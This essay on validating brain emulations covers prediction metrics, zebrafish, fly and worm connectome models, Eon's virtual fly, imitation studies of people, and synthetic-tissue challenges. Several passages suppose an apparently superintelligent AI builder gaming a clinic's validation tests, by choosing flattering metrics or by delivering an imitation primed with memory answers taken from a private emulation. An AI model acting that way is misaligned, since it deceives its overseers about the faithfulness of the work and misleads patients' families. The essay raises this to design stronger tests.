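Researchers use several scores, and none captures every kind of mismatch. Correlation measures whether two signals rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't measure their size, so a model neuron that fires 1, 2 and 3 times a second correlates perfectly with a real one that fires 10, 20 and 30 times.

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and recorded values. It does register size, but it can make a useless model look good when neurons are mostly silent. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 for predicting each neuron's probability of firing one step ahead. If neurons fired in one step out of a hundred, a model that always predicted silence would have an error of 0.01. (The zebrafish model also matched the neurons' average firing, which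 a prediction of silence would not.)

A third score, *R*², compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

*R*² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

Even a perfect model couldn't predict a recording exactly, because brains are noisy. The best score it could achieve is the noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate by repeating a stimulus and measuring how similar the animal's responses are. Suppose a neuron's responses to two showings of the same film have a correlation of 0.64. If the differences are pure noise, a model that captured everything repeatable would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either response. A model that scored 0.76 would reach 95 percent of the ceiling.

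This calculation treats everything that differs between the showings as noise, including hunger, fear and the memory of having seen the film before. If someone asked the wary nurse the same question twice, her second response might differ because the repetition had made her suspicious. An emulation that gave her average response both times could reach the ceiling without reproducing her suspicion.

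### Predicting half a minute of a fish's brain activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public prediction test based on the larval zebrafish, which is transparent enough for a microscope to film its whole brain. The test uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish, filmed for about two hours under nine conditions that included drifting patterns, flashes and darkness. A model receives about four seconds or four minutes of activity and must predict the next half minute. Its builders can train it on most of the recording from eight conditions, but the test also includes the ninth, which is left out of training.

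Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two very simple methods. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other gives each neuron's usual response to whatever the fish is being shown. Most models beat both methods overall. But when models had only four seconds of activity to work from, just 53 of 120 runs beat the usual-response method at the end of the half minute.

Given four minutes of activity, a model that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as models that could combine information across neurons, so a model could score well without accounting for how neurons affect one another. The best model for short recordings treated the recording as a video and predicted later frames without using a wiring diagram. This model is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, so a high score on this test can't show that a model is an emulation.

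AI systems are already good at producing models that predict neural activity. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI-written model that beat all the original models except when predicting a single step ahead. *Aster* (2026) reports that another AI system then produced a model that matched the best human-made one at single-step prediction, with the same error of 0.0182, but needed 190 times less computing. The AI system took about two and a half days to produce it.

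An average over the whole brain can also hide a serious local fault. Suppose a model was wrong about 1,000 of the fish's neurons for 30 seconds out of two hours, by a full unit each, or 55 times the best average error. The overall error would rise by only 0.00006, about 0.3 percent of that best average. Lueckmann and colleagues found that real errors cluster and tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably contributes to learning and memory.

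Nobody knows the noise ceiling for this test, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is the models' fault.

### What switching neurons on and off can reveal

Two models can predict the same recordings perfectly but differ in what causes what. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together. In one model a third neuron drives both, and in the other A drives B. Longer recordings won't distinguish the models if A and B keep firing together. But if an experimenter silences A, the first model predicts that B will keep firing, and the second predicts that it will stop. Perturbation tests like this can also reveal pathways that were inactive during the recording.

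*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) reports perturbation tests on a model of the fruit fly brain with 127,400 simple point neurons. The connectome determined how strongly neurons affect one another, and software predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The team took nearly all the other settings from earlier studies and adjusted only one, the effect per synapse.

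Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis fire in every run. With the connection strengths randomly shuffled, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. The model also predicted that activating a certain group of taste neurons would discourage feeding on weak sugar but would not fully block the response to strong sugar. This was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

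Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Most of the predictions came from a screen in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about 4. That is 95 percent accuracy, but predicting no movement every time would have scored 87 percent, because only 14 types caused movement. Finding 10 of those 14 while wrongly predicting movement for only one other type is more impressive. The model's accuracy on the predictions outside the screen was 84 percent.

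The model's failures seem to reflect mechanisms it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In the living fly, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a neuron that normally holds the movement back. That neuron was already silent in the model, so activating Phantom did not produce the movement. The model also failed with a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. A human emulation with similar gaps might pass tests of simple reflexes but fail to reproduce anything that depends on constant inhibition or slow chemical signals.

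### Signals that the worm's wiring doesn't show

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), researchers used light to stimulate a worm's neurons one at a time, about every 30 seconds, while recording the others in its head. They combined results from 113 worms to cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 6 percent of the measured pairs met their strict standard for showing that one neuron reliably affected the other.

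They then ran the same experiment in a model based on the worm's connectome. Where the model predicted a strong response between two neurons, the response in real worms also tended to be stronger. But across all pairs, the model's *R*² was below zero. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, the match improved but remained poor, which suggests that wrong strengths and signs were only part of the problem.

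Another part of the mismatch came from signalling that bypasses synapses. In mutant worms that can't release certain chemicals in the usual way, the measurements agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through such chemicals. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so an emulation couldn't treat them all as a slowly changing background.

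The comparison has weaknesses. The model's assumptions about timing and other properties may be wrong, and the genetically modified worms were much less active than ordinary ones. Diffusing chemicals may also matter less for fast signalling in larger brains, where they have further to travel. Even so, the measured effects predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, and researchers have begun to test newer models against them. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, stimulates simulated neurons one at a time and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements.

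Nobody could test a whole human brain this way. Testing its 86 billion neurons at a rate of one every 30 seconds would take more than 80,000 years, and the experiment still wouldn't show what happens when several neurons fire together.

### The same wiring with opposite results

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used neural recordings to test its model but not to build it. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, from the pathways flies use to see movement. The wiring left 734 settings unknown. To find them, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model to detect movement in film clips. They then compared the versions' activity with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies.

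Some neurons respond more to light appearing and others to light disappearing. Together, the 50 versions correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. However, versions with the real wiring and random settings also predicted these preferences accurately. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the model has the right wiring and the right connections marked as excitatory or inhibitory, but weak evidence that training found the right settings.

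The direction of movement was a harder test. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward movement. Versions that got this right had an average error of 5.297 on the film clips. Versions that responded to downward movement instead had an average error of 5.316, less than half a percent higher. A clinic that judged these versions only by how well they saw would have had little reason to prefer either group, but it could have told them apart with a recording from a single cell type. Selecting the versions with the correct T4c response also corrected the predictions for two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

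However, *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of this family of models, concludes that the behaviours it tested don't isolate an effect of wiring. The circuit that seemed responsible for a result also varied between trained versions.

Wiring can also be a poor guide to how individual cells respond. The Transmitter reports that the neurobiologists Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system and found that types with similar connections didn't necessarily respond similarly. Clandinin thinks connectome models may show roughly what a brain area does but not give reliable detail about each cell.

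Benjamin Cowley, who models the same system, told The Transmitter that models that follow the connectome more closely are harder to train to match recorded responses or behaviour. If that also holds for human brains, a builder judged only on activity scores would have a reason to depart from the patient's wiring. The clinic would then need to check the emulation's wiring against the scan as well as its activity against the recordings.

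### Why recordings are incomplete and usually come from other animals

Shiu and colleagues took their model's wiring from one fly and tested the model on others. Lappalainen and colleagues combined two wiring datasets and compared their model with recordings from many different flies. Using different animals is usual because mapping destroys the brain, so getting both kinds of data from one animal requires recording its activity first. Whole-brain recording also works only in a few small species, usually in genetically modified animals.

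When the wiring and recordings come from different animals, a mismatch may be an error in the model or a normal difference between individuals, and a good match shows only that the model resembles a typical member of the species. That may be enough for a scientist studying flies. To test the nurse's emulation, the clinic would need recordings from her own brain and would have to show that the emulation matched them better than it matched other people's.

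According to Google Research, until recently nobody had both mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of a significant fraction of the same brain. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, has now done both for a whole young zebrafish. Researchers can use the data to test whether knowing an individual animal's wiring improves predictions of its activity.

The best recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues found captured less than 90 percent of an animal's neurons. Randi and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the worm's head, but not all in the same worm. Some neurons glowed too faintly for their software to find, and others were too crowded to tell apart. The zebrafish's brain also changed shape during the two-hour recording, so Lueckmann and colleagues had to realign the images.

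Speed is another limitation. The zebrafish microscope took 0.9 seconds to scan the brain, while a neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. It also recorded firing only indirectly, by measuring calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. A 2026 paper in *Nature Methods*, *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, reports measuring voltage directly across "much of" the brain 200.8 times a second. That is about 180 times faster, but it doesn't show that anyone has passed 90 percent.

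Larger brains are much further from that threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest number of neurons recorded in a mouse at about a million, or 1 percent of its brain. In people, doctors and researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of the brain.

### How settings and metrics can flatter a model

Modellers choose which recordings to compare with, how to process them, and which settings to use. The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' criticisms of such choices alongside *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes a model of rat cortex by Isbister and colleagues with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. The paper reports that the model reproduced several laboratory experiments "under a single parameterization", meaning with the same settings for all of them.

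In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that the paper showed almost no raw firing rates and relied instead on "highly processed, normalized metrics". Normalising can hide large errors. Suppose real neurons go from 10 to 30 spikes a second when something touches the animal, and the model's neurons go from 1 to 3. Dividing each set of rates by its own maximum makes the two graphs identical, although the model's rates are ten times too low.

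The reviewer also questioned the claim about a single group of settings. One setting determined what percentage of the firing rates measured in animals the model should aim for. Values near 100 percent gave more realistic rates in some cases, but values of 30 percent and possibly above tended to make the neurons fire in synchronised bursts, as in epilepsy. Isbister and colleagues replied that the measured rates are probably too high, because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. They cited an earlier estimate that true rates are 10 to 30 percent of the measured ones. A second study they cited put the figure at about 30 percent, but it is weaker support because it used simulated recordings from their own model. When they ran the full model, it was stable at 25 percent and fired in bursts at 30 percent.

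Most of the comparisons with living animals used recordings of responses to whisker movements, but the model leaves out the part of the cortex that specialises in whiskers. The researchers agreed that this was a weakness and said they knew of no similar data for the areas they had modelled.

They also added plots of firing rates, though the reviewer noted that most of these were normalised too. The reviewer still considered the model a step forward, and nothing in the exchange suggests that anyone meant to mislead. Even reasonable choices can make a model look better than it is, and a builder that wanted a high score could try many more of them. A clinic could limit this by fixing the metrics and settings before the builder delivers the emulation, and by insisting on seeing the raw activity.

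### What a perfect score would leave unknown

Suppose the nurse's emulation reached the noise ceiling on every recording the clinic had withheld. If the clinic had recorded 5,000 of her neurons, the test would have covered about one in every 17 million. The emulation might match those neurons because it got the rest of her brain right, but the zebrafish models show that a system can also predict recorded neurons well without reproducing the circuits behind them.

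Scalp electrodes and brain scanners cover much more of the brain, but each of their signals combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons. In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) point out that agreement with these signals doesn't identify a unique molecular cause. The clinic might find that the emulation's brain waves matched hers and still not know whether its serotonin system was correct.

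The recordings would also cover only the situations the nurse had been in, so it would help to withhold a whole kind of situation, as Lueckmann and colleagues did, instead of random stretches of familiar ones. One of their models did badly on the withheld condition because it had relied on information about the stimuli it was trained on. The clinic could, for example, record the nurse during a staged dispute without telling the builder.

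Perturbation tests would be more informative, but in a patient they would be limited to a few places and to safe stimulation. They could show whether activating one small area had the right effect elsewhere, but miss a change that appeared only when several areas were active together.

Even a recording of her whole brain would cover only a few hours or days of her life. An emulation could match the entire recording and still learn differently from her afterward, because its rules for changing synapses were slightly wrong. If, years later, another hospital concealed its errors, her emulation might learn nothing from it.

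## Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

Judging a recording of brain activity takes a specialist, but anyone can watch an emulation move and listen to it talk, and that would probably be enough to convince many families. In March 2026, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington released a model to show how misleading such impressions can be. *The digital sphinx* describes a simulated fruit fly that walks realistically with the nervous system of a roundworm, which has no legs.

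### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Signals from 148 sensors in the simulated fly's body reach 82 of the worm's sensory neurons through links that the team assigned at random and never trained. The activity then spreads through a model of all 302 worm neurons, whose settings are also fixed. A decoder, an ordinary artificial neural network, turns the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

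Only the decoder learns, through deep reinforcement learning. It moves the legs badly at first. It receives a reward when the movement resembles that of a real walking fly, and training adjusts it to increase that reward.

The worm model only has to supply activity that is varied enough for the decoder to use. As a simplified example, imagine two worm neurons whose activity rises and falls as sin *ωt* and cos *ωt*, a quarter of a cycle apart. Any other wave of the same frequency is a mixture of the two:

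*A* sin(*ωt* + *φ*) = (*A* cos *φ*) sin *ωt* + (*A* sin *φ*) cos *ωt*

A decoder could learn two weights for each joint that give its swing the right size *A* and timing *φ*. All of the model's information about how flies walk would then be in those weights, and the two neurons would contain no information about legs.

Brunton's team therefore says a randomly connected network could move the fly's legs as well as the worm's network does. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley agrees that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness to move the legs "in a reasonable way".

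Reviewers for *eLife* objected that the team hadn't tried a random network. They also doubted that the worm's contribution was meaningless, since worms crawl by bending rhythmically and the decoder may have picked up a real rhythm. One reviewer asked how anyone would have known that the model was useless if it had contained a fly's brain with sensible connections to the body. A clinic's problem is closer to that case, because an imitation of a patient would presumably have a plausible-looking brain.

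A study from the month before had included the missing comparison, though with a different model. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a fly brain's wiring to control a simulated fly, then trained several substitutes in the same way. On the sharpest turns, the fly's heading was off by 8.3 degrees with the real wiring, 13.6 degrees with a rewired version that kept each neuron's number of connections, and 13.9 degrees with an ordinary network that had no fly wiring. A fully random network lost control on those turns, with an error of 125 degrees, but controlled straight walking with an error of about 12 degrees.

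So the wiring helped, and a random network can't always replace it. But most viewers probably wouldn't notice a five-degree difference. The winning model also treated glutamate as excitatory, which is usually wrong for the fly's brain, yet training made it the best walker of the group.

### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

Two weeks before the sphinx appeared, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

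Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account that followed the video, explains that the team combined parts that others had published. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, with input from Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints.

The parts exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust lands on the antennae, for example, the software activates the touch neurons there, and activity spreads through the brain model. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. One type sets the forward speed, two others steer, and another starts grooming. The body's own controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn these commands into leg movements.

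By Eon's own account, the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body, and used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. Eon says the results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

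Critics focused on the simulated body. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body that can already balance, walk and groom hides the brain model's mistakes. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the body's controllers turn it into a normal step. Even a random signal generator could then make the body behave like a fly. The virtual world may also have made mistakes harder to see, because it presented one task at a time, perhaps leaving only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

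Eon has a reasonable defence. Real flies divide the work in a similar way, with the brain sending commands and the nerve cord coordinating the legs, so a model of the brain alone needs something to stand in for the cord. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Carboncopies Foundation accepts that steering a body like this may be fine for some purposes. The brain model had also made correct predictions about living flies before anyone gave it a body. Philip Shiu, who built it and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. That seems a fair description of something far short of an upload.

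In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) later ran the complete brain and nerve cord of two flies in simulated bodies, with no walking controller. The models extended the proboscis towards sugar and stiffened a leg joint when something pushed it. They couldn't stand up, and they couldn't walk on six legs without tipping over. Current models therefore don't get walking, the most lifelike behaviour in Eon's video, from the wiring. The real nerve cord can coordinate six legs, so the failure probably reflects inaccuracies in the simulated body or things the models leave out, such as most electrical junctions.

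A human emulation would also need stand-ins. If the clinic connected the wary nurse's emulation to a speech system trained on recordings of her, the system might supply her accent, her favourite phrases and her habit of pausing before a joke. It could also tidy up confused output from the brain model, as Eon's controllers could tidy up a badly timed step. The clinic could test for this by connecting the same speech system to a different brain model. If her sister still recognised her, the likeness would have come from the speech system.

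### Swapping the brain for a scrambled one

Researchers use a version of that test on flies, and it can mislead them too. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put a fly's whole nervous system into a simulated body and had it look for 32 sources of odour behind walls. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of them. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits, the simulated fly reached 18 percent. The drop looks like strong evidence that the fly's own circuits were finding the way.

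Muñoz Arias rebuilt the model and found that a hand-written rule did the steering. The rule compared the smell on the two sides and slowed the legs on the side where it was stronger. The network's activity affected the search only through a single number, the valence, which measures how attractive an odour is and determined how much the rule slowed the legs. Shuffling the wiring reduced the valence from 1.50 to 0.15, which nearly switched the rule off.

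| Brain model | Sources reached, original study | Rebuilt model | Rebuilt model, valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning centre disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

A scrambled brain searched as well as the real one when the valence was fixed. With the rule switched off, the real brain reached 1.9 sources, no better than wandering at random. The rebuilt model never matched the original's score, and Muñoz Arias had to fill some gaps in the published description, so the original may differ in important ways. But the same thing could happen with an emulated person. If scrambling the nurse's brain model ruined her conversation, it would show that the conversation depended on the model in some way, perhaps only through a signal for her mood.

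Tuning can also bias the comparison between real and shuffled wiring. Modellers often adjust settings that the wiring diagram doesn't specify until the model works with the real wiring, then use the same settings for the shuffled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, proves that choosing settings by the real wiring's score favours the real wiring even if wiring makes no difference. Similarly, if someone rolls a red die and a blue die many times and keeps only the rolls where red shows 5 or 6, red will average about 5.5 and blue about 3.5, though the dice are identical.

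One model of how flies learn about odours had an accuracy 0.09 higher with the real wiring of a set of connections than with a shuffled version, even when each version was tuned separately. When Liu allowed only settings that agreed with measurements from flies, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring than with the shuffled version. At the most realistic value of one setting, the model with real wiring couldn't learn at all, so something in the model was wrong. Other results held under every method of tuning, including the finding that a fly's internal compass needs its particular wiring.

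Some behaviours distinguish real wiring from scrambled wiring much better than others. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of a fly's nerve cord and compared them with 40 rewired versions. Nineteen of the rewired networks had a higher peak score for rhythm than the real one. But the real network was much better at making opposing muscles take turns, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect alternation. No rewired network scored above 0.15. Viewers tend to notice rhythmic movement, but here it was almost no help in telling real wiring from scrambled wiring.

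A system can also move smoothly while one of its parts does nothing. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, a second 2026 study by Guan, Zhao and colleagues, describes a network that has parts named after fly neurons and controls a simulated human-shaped robot as it walks over slopes, stairs and rough ground. The network succeeded in 61 of 63 conditions, even though its visual branch was inactive throughout and changing the visual input never changed the robot's commands. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the robot walk. An emulated nurse might likewise chat normally for an afternoon while its memory system stored nothing new.

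A change of task can reveal faults like these. When a new fly connectome came out in 2026, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. In one, a fly appears to play a rhythm game, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that its maker said the system had overtrained on a single song and couldn't handle others. In many of the other projects, a flexible trained network produced the behaviour and the connectome was, in Mineault's words, "beside the point".

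### Imitating a particular person

Imitating a person in writing requires no brain model. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023) further trained the language model GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. For each question, readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that also included four of the model's, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

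Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51 percent of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80 percent. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. The answers were short and nobody could ask a follow-up question, which helped the model. But GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of 2026.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to imitate people who hadn't published anything. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and repeated about 81 percent of their answers the second time. The imitations matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers, and 69 divided by 81 gives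 the study's headline figure of 85 percent.

Imitations that knew only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71 percent on the same scale. Most of the score therefore came from knowing what kind of person was answering, and two hours of conversation added 14 points. The imitations did less well in economic games, where participants made decisions about money.

A copy can score 100 percent on this scale and still differ from the person in a consistent direction. Suppose a person takes a 100-question survey twice and gives the same answer to 81 questions. The other 19 answers may change in all directions. A copy that also differs on 19 answers would score 100 percent, even if all 19 questions were about trusting officials and the copy's answers were all more trusting than the person's.

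A later and harder test gave worse results. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built imitations of people, called digital twins, from their answers to long earlier surveys, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. An honest builder's guesses similarly pull the emulation of an unusual patient towards the average.

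The two studies are compatible. If 80 percent of people agree with a statement, an imitation that always agrees will be right 80 percent of the time without capturing any differences between people. These results mainly show that people can find an imitation convincing long before it is accurate. Newer models may do better, and a builder with a scan of the person's brain would have far more to work with than a transcript.

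### Lookup tables and mimics

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect conversation would not prove that a machine was intelligent. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as well as its programmers, but Block concluded that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because it only looks up stored replies.

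No one could build the complete table. If an hour-long conversation had 60 exchanges and the questioner had only 100 sensible remarks to choose from each time, the table would have to store 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the table to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence consists in behaving intelligently.

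Functionalists can accept all of this. They think a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role among other mental states. The table has no internal states that interact in the right way, so on their view it has no mind. Dennett argued in 1985 that, in practice, a machine that keeps up an unrestricted conversation must be working out its answers somehow, because the number of possible conversations quickly becomes enormous.

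Dennett's point is a good reason to take long, unplanned conversations more seriously than fixed questionnaires. A fixed test needs only a small table of stored answers, like the nurse's twenty. But even unplanned answers needn't come from a copy of the nurse, since a builder that understood her well could predict what she would say, as a novelist does with a character.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2024) make a related argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They start from mimicry in nature, where one species gains by looking like another. The viceroy butterfly, for example, looks like the monarch, which birds avoid because it tastes bad. If an animal has a pattern because of its effect on observers, the pattern is poor evidence of whatever it normally indicates. In the same way, when a machine behaves like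 a human because its makers wanted it to seem human, observers can't infer from that behaviour that it is conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't claim that mimics must lack what they appear to have. The viceroy butterfly, for example, is about as distasteful to birds as the monarch it resembles. Researchers long assumed that it was harmless and tasty, until Ritland and Brower found otherwise in 1991 by feeding birds butterflies whose wings had been removed. A functionalist might reply to the mimicry argument that a machine's origin is irrelevant if its internal organisation is right. Even if that is true, someone would still have to find out what the organisation is, and they can't learn that from a mimic's behaviour.

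If an emulation made the same jokes as the nurse, and the builder that assembled it from her scan had never heard her speak, the most likely explanation would be that the jokes came from the scan and not from mimicry. Each time the builder adjusts the emulation to sound more like recordings of her, the resemblance becomes weaker evidence, even if the adjustments improve the emulation.

### Questions only the person could answer

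Behaviour is still good at exposing failures. If the emulated nurse doesn't recognise her sister, something has gone wrong, whatever the wiring looks like. How much a success is worth depends on how often an imitation would succeed too:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a faithful copy passes) / (chance that an imitation passes)

Suppose a faithful copy would get through a family dinner 99 percent of the time and a good imitation 95 percent of the time. A copy is then only 1.04 times as likely to pass, so someone who started out 50 percent confident of having a copy would be about 51 percent confident after the dinner went well. If the family instead asked about something that no record contains, a faithful copy of the nurse might have a 90 percent chance of remembering it and an imitation a 5 percent chance of guessing it. A correct answer would be 18 times as likely from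 a copy, which would raise the confidence from 50 percent to about 95 percent. A second correct answer, to an unrelated question of the same kind, would raise it to 99.7 percent.

A memory that no record contains is hard to find. A childhood story may be in an old letter, and writing down an answer for the examiners creates a record. The nurse could instead bury a coin and tell nobody. The examiners could then check her emulation's answer by digging where it sends them, without anyone having recorded the spot. She would have to bury the coin away from cameras and long enough before the scan for the memory to settle.

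The clinic should also ask about things that never happened. If it asked about the weather on a plausible but made-up holiday, the real nurse would usually say she doesn't remember going. An imitation, or an emulation that fills gaps too readily, might describe the weather. Real people also accept some false memories, so the clinic would need to have tried similar questions on the nurse beforehand.

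All of these tests assume that the builder can get the answers only by making a faithful copy. That would be reasonable if the builder had only letters and recordings to train an imitation on, but it also has the scan. If it can read memories directly from the synapses, it can give an imitation the coin's location, and the imitation is then as likely to pass as a faithful emulation. Even without knowing how memories are stored, the builder could run a faithful emulation in private, ask it where the coin was, and deliver an imitation that has been given the answer.

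A correct answer would still show that the memory survived preservation and scanning and that the builder could recover it. It would be stronger evidence if the clinic had withheld the nurse's letters, recordings and medical notes from the builder. Her way of speaking would then also have to come from the scan, so every ordinary conversation would be a test. However, the clinic might struggle to be sure that a superintelligent builder had no other source of information about her, since most people leave traces on other people's devices.

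Testing a few memories also doesn't show that the rest are correct. If the emulation answered 20 randomly chosen questions correctly, up to about 14 percent of her memories could still be wrong at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. The questions wouldn't reveal a change in her values either.

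## Rehearsals on synthetic tissue and animals

Nobody has a complete list of what the nurse remembers, so the clinic can only sample her emulation's memories. The clinic could learn more about the builder by first testing it on brains whose contents somebody already knows. In staged validation, a method has to succeed where people know the right answer before anyone relies on it where they don't. The stages could start with artificial tissue, move through increasingly complex animals, and end with a person.

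### Tissue with a known answer

The Carboncopies Foundation is preparing an early stage of these rehearsals. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* compares the project with ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that helped researchers compare and improve their image-recognition programs. People can label a picture by looking at it, but nobody can look at a brain and write down everything its circuits do, so the foundation makes synthetic tissue. Its software grows virtual neurons that contain a circuit with a known function, then generates the images that an electron microscope would have taken of them. Entrants receive only these simulated scans and have to return a working model.

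The scorers compare the model's wiring with the true wiring and list the edits that would make the two match, such as adding or deleting a connection. Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* gives more weight to function, which the scorers check by running the same tests on the model and the original. Carboncopies' *BrainGenix-EVM* lists more scores for synapses, neuron types and activity, but warns that some may not work yet.

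One practice circuit has seven neurons, five excitatory and two inhibitory, and computes "exclusive or" (XOR). Its output neuron should fire only when exactly one of its two input neurons fires. In one possible arrangement, each input excites its own middle neuron, and either middle neuron can make the output fire. Each input also excites an inhibitory neuron that suppresses the other input's middle neuron. Suppose excitation adds 10 units, inhibition subtracts 5, and a middle neuron needs 8 to fire. If one input fires, its middle neuron receives 10 units and makes the output fire, but if both fire, each middle neuron is left with 5 and the output stays silent.

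Now suppose the builder gets every connection right but sets one inhibitory synapse to 1 unit instead of 5. A check of the wiring alone would find nothing wrong. The model also behaves correctly with no input and with either input alone. With both inputs, though, one middle neuron receives 9 units and the output fires when it shouldn't. Testers can easily try all four input combinations here, but a circuit with 40 inputs would have about a trillion.

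Another practice circuit stores seven places in a T-shaped maze. Some cells in a rodent's brain also store places, by firing when the animal is in a particular spot. In the circuit, the neurons for each place excite one another, so activating some of them can bring back the whole pattern. If a place had ten neurons and each needed four signals to fire, a cue that activated five of them would activate the other five. If the builder made every synapse half as strong, those five signals would add up to only 2.5, and the memory would not return.

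Because the designers know that the circuit holds exactly seven places, testers could also look for an eighth, which would be an invented memory. Invented memories are much harder to identify in a person.

Carboncopies says it does not know whether its assumptions about the neural code, the way neurons represent information, are correct, and it thinks some are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. It defends its approach by arguing that real brains will also surprise researchers, who can think of the artificial tissue as coming from a newly discovered species.

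This is a good argument for using the challenge to find weak methods. A method that can't recover seven places from clean artificial data probably isn't ready for a patient, although a builder trained on real brains might fail only because the tissue is unrealistic. Success is weaker evidence because the foundation publishes the types of circuit it uses. A builder could recognise a type from a few clues and fill in the rest from the list, which it couldn't do for the nurse because no such list exists.

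In its December 2025 newsletter, Carboncopies (2025) said that the challenge was approaching launch and that no one had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

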